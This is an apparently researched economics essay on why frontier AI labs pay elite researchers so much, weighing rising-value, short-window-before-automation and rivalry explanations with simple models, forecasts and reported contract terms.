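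Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's offers in much the same way in July 2025. *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'* (Shein, 2025) reports him saying that if a company is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, it makes sense to do whatever it takes to get the top 50 to 70 researchers. He also told The Information that this pay was quite small compared with the investment in data centers. In the same interview, he disputed many of the reported figures but acknowledged "an absolute premium" for the best people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zuckerberg had every reason to make his spending sound sensible, but his reasoning is the same as Rosen's, and it suggests that at least one employer saw the packages as a small addition to the cost of the chips.

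The $500 million applies only to someone whose choices govern the whole $10 billion. If 60 researchers share that budget equally, each directs about $167 million, and a 5% better choice is worth about $8 million a year. *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Zuckerberg thought a dozen or a couple dozen elite researchers were enough for a major advance. If 20 people share the budget equally, each person's 5% edge is worth $25 million a year to their employer. Matt Deitke's package averaged $62.5 million a year. Counting only the compute saved, a 5% edge would cover that if he directed $1.25 billion of compute a year.

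Large research programs may also be harder to steer than small ones. If the value of good judgment grew only with the square root of the budget (a γ of 0.5 in the executives' equation), ten times the compute would raise that value from $50 million to about $158 million.

The compute that good judgment saves may understate its value. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests skill at designing and interpreting experiments, defines this part of research taste as a multiplier on experiment compute. A researcher with twice the taste reaches the same result with half the compute. In the test, each experiment has to finish before the next begins, so she also reaches it in half the time. A lab can't get the same speedup just by using a larger cluster, because more chips allow more experiments in each round but no more rounds of learning from the results. Epoch AI adds that labs may believe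 they are racing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, in which case even a slightly better chance of winning would justify very high pay.

### How fast agents make judgment the bottleneck

So far the argument would work without any automation, since it needs only large budgets. Agents add a second reason for judgment to gain value. Suppose judgment takes 10% of the time in a research project and agents do the other 90% ten times faster. The project now takes this fraction of its old time:

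0.10 + 0.90/10 = 0.19

Output rises by a factor of 1/0.19, or about 5.3. Judgment takes up about 53% of the remaining time (0.10/0.19). Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. Output can't rise more than tenfold while judgment takes as long as before, however fast the agents become.

| Speed of agents on the other 90% | Research output | Judgment's share of the time | Further gain if judgment takes half as long |
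|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 53% | 36% |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 92% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows why automation makes a better judge so much more valuable. Before automation, someone who made equally sound decisions in half the time would let the lab finish about 0.05 more projects for every project it originally finished. With agents that are ten times faster, she would add almost 1.9 projects on the same baseline, about 36 times as many.

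These numbers hold only if agents speed up everything except judgment, including the hours experiments spend running on chips. If those hours take 40% of a project and agents can't shorten them, output rises only to 1.8 times its original level, and judgment's share of the time rises only to 18%. A researcher with good judgment may then also help by avoiding experiments that would waste chip time.

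Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends this reasoning to the research budget. His model divides research into many tasks and asks how a lab should split its money between people and machines, which include AI but also equipment such as microscopes. Jones reports estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the typical field has bottlenecks about as strong as those in Amdahl's law. At that strength, people's share of the budget is

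share = 1 / (1 + a / ((1 − a) × √k))

where a is the fraction of tasks that machines do and k is how many times more cost-effective than people they are at those tasks. If machines do half the tasks and are four times as cost-effective, people get two-thirds of the money. If the machines become 100 times as cost-effective at the same tasks, people get 91%. The lab needs to spend very little on the machines by then, and the human tasks limit its progress.

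The bottleneck argument has a gap, because a larger share for people could still mean that a lab hires more of them at the same pay. A lab that is short of hours of judgment could hire more people with adequate judgment and have them work in parallel. Amdahl's law therefore gives a reason to pay more to anyone who can do the scarce task. The case for superstar pay also requires that several adequate judges can't replace an excellent one.

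Economists use the O-ring model to describe work in which one weak part can spoil the whole. Suppose a research project succeeds only if the researcher picks a good question and the code works. If she picks well 80% of the time and the code works half the time, 40% of her projects succeed, and picking well 90% of the time would add 5 percentage points. Once agents get the code right 90% of the time, the same improvement in her judgment adds 9 points. In this example, better agents raise the value of choosing well, and hiring more people who choose badly would not help.

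In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income for this reason. People can also put the time they save into their remaining tasks and do them better. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in May 2026 when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans points out that the job could instead shrink, leaving less work for fewer people. The outcome depends partly on demand. Frontier labs have more ideas than chips to test them on, so they seem unlikely to run out of decisions to make.

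### Large pay gaps can come from small quality gaps

Epoch AI predicts that pay for superstar researchers will keep growing. It expects more people to use AI, and to use it more heavily, which will make each improvement to a model worth more. It also expects research to become more like managing many AI agents, which should favor people with deep intuitions about research and years of experience running teams. Even $100 million a year might not be enough to hire them. Public information from 2026 is not yet enough to confirm or refute this prediction, because firms disclosed so few of the terms on which researchers changed jobs.

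The same essay warns against treating pay as a measure of ability. Superstars at frontier labs may earn over a hundred times as much as the average AI postdoc, but they need not be a hundred times better. In the invented example above, a researcher who was 10% better earned eleven times as much. How much better the top researchers are affects forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself. If they were a hundred times better, an AI system that copied one of them would speed up research far more than a system that copied an average researcher, but the extra gain would be much smaller if the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap.

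Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that superstar pay can arise in markets without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not lead to large differences in earnings. So the pay gap alone is poor evidence of the size of the quality gap.

A researcher's record can mislead in the same way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that two equally able researchers with unequal compute budgets will produce unequal bodies of work, and that people will credit the researcher rather than the compute. A lab that gives its stars the most chips will therefore tend to see them produce the most, even if they are no more able than their colleagues.

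Whether a highly paid researcher is also decisive depends on how much better she is than other researchers. In the equation Tadepalli uses, progress grows with compute to the power of 0.45. If one researcher made all of a lab's experiments 5% more productive, the lab would progress about 2.2% faster and after a year would be about eight days ahead of an otherwise identical lab. At a lab with $10 billion of compute, that could justify paying her hundreds of millions of dollars, but the other lab's models would be barely worse. The superstar who gets three insights where others get two has a 50% edge. If her judgment governed every experiment, the lab would progress about 20% faster and gain more than ten weeks in a year. Rosen's theory is compatible with either a 5% or a 50% edge, so choosing between them requires measuring directly how much researchers differ.

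### When automation lowers the value of the best researchers

The bottleneck argument holds only while people still do the scarce step. In Jones's model, people's share of the budget rises when machines get better at the tasks they already do, and falls when machines take over new ones. If machines are 100 times as cost-effective as people, people get 91% of the budget when machines do half the tasks, 53% when machines do 90%, and 9% when machines do 99%. Machines are already taking on work that requires judgment. The best model on *TasteVal* matched expert results with less than half the compute.

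Pay could also fall behind a researcher's contribution before that happens. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, the firm has a better alternative to the worker, even if the worker's contribution is still growing. That would weaken the researcher's position in the next negotiation.

In the apple-picking model, people can remain necessary without becoming more productive. The share of apples left on the tree is

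λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people. The lab should spend only on agents until they have picked about 93% of the apples they can reach, then spend the rest on people.

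But the people are no better at picking than before. A dollar spent on them still removes the same percentage of the remaining apples, and fewer remain. If a new generation of agents can reach 90% of the apples, people pick only a quarter as many per dollar as they did after the earlier agents had finished. Cunningham and Shetty deliberately leave out the help that agents give to people, which is a large omission for testing the view that automation makes the best researchers more valuable. Their model does show that a lab's continued spending on researchers is weak evidence for that view, because a lab would keep paying people to pick the top apples even if agents did nothing to help those people.

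The other requirement is that few people can do the step that remains. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on wages depends on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise. Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The clerk is left with the unusual cases and the clients, so fewer people qualify for the job, and pay can rise even as employment falls. If software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people qualify and pay can fall.

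Automation could make the best AI researchers either more or less valuable. Coding and monitoring are more routine than choosing a research direction, so automating them should leave a more demanding job. But the need for engineering skill has also kept people out. Someone with excellent judgment who could not get an idea working on thousands of chips was of limited use to a frontier lab, and agents can now do much of that work. Labs might then find people with good judgment in many more places than they look today.

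Automation could also narrow the gap between the researchers that AI labs already employ. Epoch AI mentions that if research output is the product of several skills, it has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small share of people account for a large share of the total. A researcher who is twice as good as her colleagues at each of three skills is eight times as productive. If agents then supply two of those skills equally well to everyone, she is only twice as productive, and her advantage falls from 700% of a colleague's output to 100%. Her employer's compute budget would have to grow sevenfold for the smaller advantage to be worth as much as the old one.

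## The view that high pay reflects a short window before automation

If agents learn to choose experiments as well as the best people do, a lab will have little reason to pay someone tens of millions of dollars a year to choose them. On the short-window view, labs expect this to happen within a few years and are paying record amounts for researchers' work until then. Buyers normally pay less for something that will soon lose its value, but the high pay makes sense if research done in those years is worth far more than ordinary research, for example because it determines which lab automates research first.

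### When labs expect to automate research

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). By its own measurements, the company met the first target. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Labs pay elite researchers largely for choosing the right questions, so this system would compete with them much more directly than the intern does.

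OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that its systems were closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher. That estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, and the last 20% may well include the judgment that labs pay most for.

Anthropic has not set such a date. It reports that the length of the tasks its models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, and it thinks AI could handle tasks that take a skilled person weeks in 2027. It also suggests that research taste might be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can check an explanation of a joke in seconds, while a lab may need months and a great deal of compute to find out whether a research direction was good. A model therefore gets much less feedback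 from which to learn research taste.

A reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a short online argument that AI could develop far better research taste than any person, proposes a possible way around this by training models to predict the results of experiments. A model could practice on tens of thousands of experiments, far more than any human researcher could, and learn from whether each prediction was right. A lab could then skip experiments whose results the model could reliably predict.

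In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimates a 30% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no people involved by the end of 2027, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. If it has not happened by the end of 2027, these figures imply about a 43% chance that it happens during 2028 (0.30/0.70). Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he doesn't think it has to, because he believes most progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

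All these forecasts come from people whose companies benefit when investors believe them. The forecasts are still relevant to pay, because how much a firm will pay depends on what it expects, whether or not it is right.

### Why the last few years could be worth so much

An early lead might compound. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* describes a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each as good as the best human and 50 times faster. Its best guess is that this company would progress about 20 times as fast as an ordinary AI company.

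If that guess is right, a small difference between labs before automation could become a large one after it. The researcher with a 5% edge puts her lab about eight days ahead of an identical rival after a year. If her lab then automates research eight days before the rival and speeds up 20 times, it will have made the equivalent of 160 days of progress at the old pace by the time the rival automates. With a 50% edge, the lead would be ten weeks, which would become almost four years of progress.

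However, the rival would still be only eight days behind, and it will stay eight days behind if it follows the same path. Meanwhile, the gap between the two labs' models grows. That gap matters if the leader can use its better models to win customers or buy up chips before the rival catches up. It matters much less if the rival can copy the leader's ideas, or if new ideas become so hard to find that both labs slow down.

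A firm that believes in a decisive lead could justify very high salaries. If that lead is worth $1 trillion and one researcher raises the firm's chance of winning it by a tenth of a percentage point, she is worth $1 billion to the firm, even if it doesn't need her afterward. Elite researchers as a group might decide which firm leads for many years and then lose their jobs to the systems they helped build. But even a researcher worth $1 billion is hardly decisive on her own if she changes the odds by only a tenth of a point.

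### Who applies this reasoning to pay

The argument about pay comes mostly from commentators. Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's offers by comparing them with the cost of data centers, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements on automation don't link their timelines to researchers' pay.

Epoch AI comes close to this view when it ties Meta's offers to an "all in or nothing" race, but it also expects superstar pay to keep growing. A race can therefore explain high pay even if no one expects the pay to end soon.

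*AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to researchers' bargaining power. Staff can influence a lab by threatening to leave only if their departure would create a problem the lab can't otherwise solve. The post warns that safety researchers may be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months, because AI is taking over more of their work. But this argument is about safety researchers, some of them junior, and a lab could manage without them long before it could manage without its best people.

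Some workers also believe that time is short. *Against the permanent underclass* describes people in technology circles trying to earn as much as they can in what they think are their last few years of earning potential, though it calls the whole idea of a "permanent underclass" close to farcical. In an essay carried by CuencaHighLife, Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old startup founder, says his peers feel that this year is a person's "last chance to be a part of the innovation."

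If elite researchers share this belief, they should prefer cash now to promises of money later. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* cites a report that Dario Amodei worries new hires are joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. That is consistent with researchers rushing to earn before their work is automated, but people in every industry take jobs for the money.

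This view is harder to reconcile with the researchers who left large firms in 2026 to start companies. Startup shares can take years to turn into cash, so they are a strange choice for someone who expects only two more years of high earnings. But a stake in a company that automates research, as Jeff Dean's new firm hopes to do, could keep paying after the founder's skills had lost their value.

The timing also fits the view poorly. Meta made its famous offers in the summer of 2025, months before OpenAI announced its dates, although labs may have had similar expectations in private. *Why Meta is paying AI engineers $100M* reports that many people who trained models earned $5 million to $10 million a year even before those offers. It gives much the same explanation as Zuckerberg, that salaries are small compared with the cost of chips. That explanation applies no matter how long a company expects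 to need its researchers.

### What a price can reveal

A simple model shows how much a firm's expectations should affect what it pays. Suppose a researcher adds v to the firm's profits each year, and the firm discounts future money at a rate r. At the end of each year there is a chance h, the obsolescence rate, that AI makes her contribution replaceable, and from then on she adds nothing extra. Her lasting worth W is this year's v plus, if AI has not replaced her, the same W again a year from now:

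W = (v + (1 − h) × W) / (1 + r)

Solving for W gives

W = v / (r + h)

If v is $100 million and r is 10%, she is worth $1 billion when h is zero. When h is 50%, she is worth about $167 million, because the firm expects only about two years of useful work from her.

If rival firms bid her pay up to what she adds, we can infer v from one year's pay, but not h, because the firm gets the first year's work whatever h is. The firm has to factor h into her pay only when it makes a long commitment that it must honor even if AI replaces her. The table gives the most a firm should pay today for such a commitment, again with v at $100 million and r at 10%.

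| Obsolescence rate | One year | Four years | Ten years | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $91 million | $317 million | $614 million | $1 billion |
| 10% | $91 million | $276 million | $433 million | $500 million |
| 25% | $91 million | $224 million | $280 million | $286 million |
| 50% | $91 million | $160 million | $167 million | $167 million |

The first column is $91 million rather than $100 million because the value arrives at the end of the year. A firm that expects automation soon should pay almost nothing extra to extend a guarantee from four years to ten, while a firm that doesn't expect it at all should pay nearly twice as much for ten years as for four.

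It is hard to infer h from a real offer. *Wired* reported a Meta package of $300 million over four years. If Meta guaranteed all of it, paid $100 million in the first year and spread the rest evenly, the package would have a present value of about $242 million at a discount rate of 10%. If the researcher adds $100 million a year, that implies an h of about 20%, but if she adds only $76 million a year, it implies an h of zero. Outsiders don't know v nearly that precisely, and the large first payment may partly replace stock the recruit gave up.

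There is also no public sign that Meta guaranteed the money. A firm that can stop paying once an AI agent takes over the job could offer $100 million a year for ten years while expecting to pay for only two. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* notes that AI employment agreements are short-term, unlike the long contracts many athletes sign, so we can probably infer little about h from them.

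### How pay can rise until automation is complete

The formula treats v as fixed, but automation may raise it for a while. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers first take only the jobs where they have the largest advantage. Wages rise at this stage because more productive machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Later, when computers do most jobs, wages can fall as machines compete directly with people.

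A researcher's pay could rise steeply until agents match her judgment, then fall. Suppose that faster agents double the value of her judgment each year, from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million. In the fourth year agents match her judgment, and the lab can get the same decisions for $1 million of computing, so it will not pay her much more than that. If the agents had never matched her, she would have been worth $800 million that year. The rising-value and short-window views therefore predict identical pay for the first three years, and a record contract in the third year is equally good evidence for both.

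Growth in v also makes long guarantees a less reliable test of h. Suppose one firm puts h at 50% and expects the researcher's value to grow by 50% a year for as long as AI doesn't replace her. On average, it expects her to be worth half of $150 million next year, or $75 million. A second firm puts h at 25% and expects no growth, so it also expects $75 million. The two firms' expectations match in every later year too, and both would value her at about $286 million. An observer can therefore infer h from a long guarantee only if they already know how fast the firm expects her value to grow.

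The views differ on whether there is a last human step. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) presents an economic model in which machines automate increasingly complex tasks. If complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, in less than five years in one aggressive scenario. The model can also produce an ever-smaller group of superstars whose wages keep growing while automation devalues most other workers. Elite AI researchers would be obvious candidates for that group if research always has harder problems that people can solve and machines can't.

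*The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that software experts are extremely expensive compared with AI, so if AI does match the best researchers, ordinary business reasons would be enough for a lab to replace them or move them away from the important work.

High pay might even hasten the automation of elite researchers' work. The first agents able to do a whole remote job may be expensive to run and in short supply, and *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* suggests that firms would use them first where human salaries are highest. An agent that costs $10 million a year to run would save money if it replaced a researcher on $60 million, but not a programmer on $200,000. In the model's terms, a high v could raise h. Still, the elite researcher's job is probably among the hardest to automate, and a high salary doesn't make it easier.

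### Reasons the window could stay open longer

Labs may automate research later than they predict. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reports that by November the agents were still failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. These failures are in engineering, which most people expected AI to master before research judgment. A lab that set h at 50% when the right figure was 10% would value a researcher at $167 million instead of $500 million. If anything, then, a firm that expected automation too soon would offer too little for a long commitment.

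Labs may also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on safety standards. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks progress will increasingly depend on how confident labs are that they can monitor their models. Such a slowdown could delay OpenAI's 2028 target, which Pachocki himself presented alongside Altman. It would keep human researchers necessary for longer, though each researcher would contribute less if the lab ran fewer experiments.

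Clark thinks that if automated AI research has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI probably has some fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix. If Clark's odds are treated as the odds that AI replaces her, a researcher who starts in January 2027 and adds $100 million a year is worth about $211 million when h stays at 43% after 2028. If h drops to 5% because the approach has failed, she is worth about $369 million, and about 60% of that comes from the 40% chance that automation does not arrive by the end of 2028. A lab could therefore expect to automate research by then and still pay her mainly because it might be wrong.

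Elite researchers might not become redundant even if, as Clark describes, a model could train its successor without any people. The model might do this less well alone than with excellent researchers. Clark says that relatively uncreative systems would improve themselves more slowly than systems with original ideas. A lab with a large enough compute budget would pay for a researcher as long as that person could speed up the less creative systems.

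Of the futures Anthropic describes in its forecast, it thinks the most likely for now is one in which AI does most of the development work while people still set research directions and judge the results. It also acknowledges that progress could stall because more compute and data might not give AI the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, though it considers this unlikely.

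A model that has learned research taste may still need people to set its goals. It could identify the experiment most likely to make a model better at coding, but taste doesn't determine whether the lab should prioritize coding ability or safety, or how much risk is acceptable in a training run. OpenAI says its people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and Pachocki describes keeping people part of the process as the central challenge of automating research. Societies could insist on keeping people involved. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* considers "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, that people keep for themselves even when machines could do them, and finds that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing.

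That would preserve human control, but it wouldn't necessarily keep elite researchers' pay high. Executives, safety staff or regulators could make many of these decisions, since approving a training run doesn't require being the best in the world at designing one.

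## The view that prices reflect rivalry, and what contract terms can show

A lab can have good reason to offer a researcher $100 million without any opinion on when AI will replace her. It may want to keep her from a competitor or learn the results of expensive experiments it never ran. Part of the money may only replace stock she gives up by moving, and the bidders may be so rich that neither has to stop bidding early. On the rivalry view, these factors explain most of the price.

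### Paying to keep someone from a rival

Suppose a well-known researcher is leaving a startup and two labs want her. Her work would earn $30 million for the lab that hires her. It would also cost the other lab $70 million, perhaps because that lab would have to cut prices to keep its customers. If a lab hires her at a price p (in millions), it ends up with 30 − p. If its rival hires her, it ends up with −70. It should therefore keep bidding as long as

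30 − p > −70, or p < 100

A bid of almost $100 million makes sense if her work is worth $30 million to the lab and the lab itself would lose $70 million if a rival hired her. Harming a competitor is worth nothing to a lab unless the lab gains something or avoids a loss.

If both labs reason this way, they will bid the price up to nearly $100 million. Both then end up about $70 million worse off than if she had never come on the market. Epoch AI compares the race between labs to high-frequency trading, where firms spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

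Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, analyzed sales in which a buyer suffers if someone else gets the object. They found that the seller can collect money even from buyers who don't get the object. If the harm is much larger than the object's value, the seller does best by collecting payments and selling to nobody. In the example, each lab would pay up to $70 million to stop the researcher from joining the other, so in theory she could collect $140 million by joining neither.

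A person at a large Chinese technology company described a strategy a little like this to 智能涌现. The company picked out the ten most important people at a competitor and tried to hire all of them. When people turned it down, it encouraged them to start their own companies and offered to help them find investors. The company gets no work from these founders, so the main benefit is a weaker competitor. This is a single anonymous account, but the strategy is hard to explain without rivalry.

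A dominant firm can also use high pay against startups that don't exist yet. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, model a market in which an established firm sets researchers' wages and potential competitors then decide whether to enter. A competitor that needs one researcher enters only if

chance of a breakthrough × profit from a breakthrough > researcher's wage

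If a breakthrough would earn $1 billion, a wage of $10 million keeps out startups with less than a 1% chance of making one, and a wage of $50 million keeps out those with less than a 5% chance. Raising wages to keep out startups works best when higher pay attracts few new researchers to the field. Using US patents from 1970 to 2019, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in the value of a field's patents attracts only 0.14% more inventors.

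The AI market fits this model only partly. The model has one dominant employer in each field, while AI has several rich ones. High pay also hasn't stopped well-known researchers from founding startups that investors value at billions of dollars.

An established firm might even hire an inventor and shelve her idea because it threatens a product the firm already sells. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, looked for signs of this among more than 760,000 US inventors. When a large established firm hired an inventor, the inventor's earnings rose 12.6% and innovative output fell 6% to 11%, compared with inventors hired by young firms.

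There is little sign that frontier labs do this. Andrew Tulloch worked in Meta's TBD Lab, which Albergotti describes as the center of Mark Zuckerberg's AI strategy. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who move to industry publish less but patent more.

Keeping a researcher from a rival is worth money only if she would make a real difference there. A lab can also limit the damage by employing others who can do similar work. According to a ByteDance employee quoted by 智能涌现, the company's Seed team keeps two groups of similar ability in core research areas, so one can take over if a competitor hires the other away. If a lab in the example could cut its possible loss from $70 million to $10 million this way, it should stop bidding at $40 million.

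### Paying for the results of expensive experiments

Researchers also know trade secrets. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a model's "recipe", which covers its size, the mix of training data, the training method and many smaller tricks. 智能涌现 reports that one full experiment on a large model can cost over 100 million yuan, about $14 million. A new hire who knows that ten such experiments failed saves her new lab about $140 million if it would otherwise have run them all.

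One of the article's examples is Zhou Chang, who was responsible for pretraining Alibaba's multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text, before he joined ByteDance in 2024. 智能涌现 credits him with a rapid breakthrough there that became the basis for ByteDance's video generator, Seedance. But the article picks out moves that went well, and Zhou's good judgment may have mattered as much as the recipes he brought from Alibaba.

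A secret is worth less once other labs know it. Some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, so a lab can learn part of a recipe without hiring anyone. Turnover spreads the rest. The People in AI count, which relies on LinkedIn profiles, implies that about 19% of Meta's research scientists left within a year, according to 宁明亮Seerning. If 20 people know a secret and each independently has a 19% chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is

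1 − 0.81^20 ≈ 98.5%

If only five people know it, the chance is still 65%. The chance of a leak is lower, because some of those who leave will not join a competitor and others will honor their confidentiality agreements.

It is unclear how fast methods spread between labs, and this matters a lot for pay. Suppose a secret is at first worth $100 million a year. If that rate halves every six months, the secret is worth about $72 million in total. If it halves every two years, the total is about $289 million. In both cases the secret is worth most at the start, so a lab could sensibly pay a large signing bonus for it even if the lab expected to need human researchers for decades.

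### Replacing lost stock and bidding with very large budgets

Some of the money in a headline pay package only replaces what the researcher gives up by leaving her old employer. Meta's signing bonuses could be higher for recruits who would have to give up significant startup equity, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple's head of foundation models more than $200M*. If a researcher would forfeit $60 million in stock by leaving, a $100 million package over four years leaves her only $40 million ahead, or $10 million a year, before subtracting her old salary.

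AI researchers can hold stock worth tens of millions of dollars. When OpenAI let employees sell shares in October 2025, 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, 宁明亮Seerning reports. They would have kept those shares if they had left, but many probably also held unvested stock that they would have lost. When investors value OpenAI more highly, Meta has to offer OpenAI's researchers more, even if Meta's view of their work hasn't changed.

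Large budgets can also raise pay. By 宁明亮Seerning's count, the four biggest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Matt Deitke's $62.5 million a year is less than 0.01% of that. When only one bidder for a researcher is rich, it needs to offer only slightly more than the others can afford, but when two are rich, the price can rise to the full value of hiring her. Even a large budget doesn't justify paying more than that.

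If prices reflect rivalry, pay should depend on the buyers' finances. 宁明亮Seerning expects pay to come under pressure if cash runs short, and points out that Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed its operating cash flow. If pay fell during a cash shortage without any sudden improvement in AI agents, that would be good evidence for the rivalry view.

The pay increases so far fit this view fairly well. Pay jumped in the United States when Meta began its hiring campaign. In China, ByteDance had made the most generous offers until Tencent began recruiting aggressively too. AI was also improving throughout this period, so the timing doesn't rule out the other views.

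A famous hire can also attract others. A recruiter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer compared this to a football team signing a star quarterback, but warned against collecting a "trophy case of researchers". A firm that wants to build a new lab quickly, as Meta did, may pay its first recruits partly for this effect.

### The winner's curse

Competition can also push a researcher's price above her value to any bidder. Suppose she is worth exactly $50 million to each of five labs, but none knows this. Each lab's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $25 million to $75 million, so the estimates are right on average. If each lab bids until the price reaches its estimate, the lab with the highest estimate wins and pays roughly the second-highest estimate. With five bidders, that price averages about $58 million, so the winner overpays by about $8 million. With ten bidders, it averages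 about $66 million.

Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. Experienced bidders can avoid it by bidding less than their estimates. The curse is also weaker when a researcher really is worth more to one lab than to another, for example because she knows how to fix a problem that only one of them has.

Every lab has to guess how long human research skill will stay valuable. Other things equal, the lab that expects it to last longest will bid the most. A record contract would therefore reflect that lab's expectation, and most labs could still expect automation much sooner.

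A researcher's current employer usually has the best information about her, so its decision not to match an offer may be a sign that she is worth less than the offer. Apple declined to match Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang, and Sam Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's early offers. Both are weak evidence, because Apple may have wanted to protect its pay scale and Altman had good reason to play down OpenAI's losses.

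### What contracts could reveal

A lab could have any of these motives whether it expects automation soon or never. Contract terms and other market prices should distinguish the three views better than total pay does, because the views differ on when the firm benefits from what it pays.

| Evidence | Rising-value view | Short-window view | Rivalry view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed years | Long, to keep someone whose value is growing | Short, or long with a right to stop paying | Long enough to outlast the contest with a rival |
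| Vesting schedule | Slow, with much of the stock in later years | Fast, because most of the useful work comes early | At least as attractive as rivals' terms |
| Performance conditions | Research results over many years | Research results within a year or two | Few research conditions, since staying away from rivals has value by itself |
| Exit rights | Leaving is costly even late in the contract | Leaving is costly mainly in the early years | Leaving is costly for as long as rivals want her |
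| Top and entry-level pay | The gap widens as agents take over junior work | Entry-level pay falls first, then top pay | Pay rises at any level where firms compete |
| Teams and startups | High prices for a few people with excellent judgment | High prices for teams that can start work at once | Prices jump when a second buyer appears |

There is little evidence about how many years of pay these contracts guarantee. Deitke's reported package covered four years, but that is the usual vesting period for stock in the industry, so Meta may have chosen it out of habit. Tulloch's first offer covered at least six years. A guarantee that long would count strongly against the short-window view, but there is no public sign that Meta guaranteed the money.

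Reports conflict on how quickly Meta's stock grants vest. OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, a summary of *Wired*'s reporting, says that stock in Meta's largest offers vested immediately in the first year. That fits the short-window view, but the stock could also have been compensation for stock that recruits gave up when they left their previous employers. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta's grants may take longer than the usual four years to vest and that employees who leave early may forfeit shares. Both reports could be true if Meta gave recruits different terms, or if the first year's stock vested quickly and the rest slowly.

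OpenAI's vesting rules are clearer. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, explains that new employees at most startups wait a year before they own any of their stock, and then receive the first 25% at once. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it in December. xAI made a similar change between those two dates, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

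OpenAI ended a vesting restriction so that new employees could take risks without fearing that they would lose their first stock if the company let them go, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). Rivalry seems a simpler explanation for this change than workers' fear of automation, because it applied to new hires generally and a competitor had just made a similar one. Still, a worker who expected AI to replace her within a year would value it.

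Pang's package is the best example of performance conditions. Most of it depended on stock performance targets and on how long he stayed, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so one researcher's work has only a small effect on its share price. If Meta had mainly wanted to reward good research, it could have tied his pay to the models he worked on, although staff might have gamed that measure.

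Meta uses similar conditions for executives who don't do research. Three of them could receive about $921 million each under a plan that depends heavily on the share price, according to *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The conditions in Pang's contract may therefore have more to do with how Meta generally pays senior people than with any forecast about AI research.

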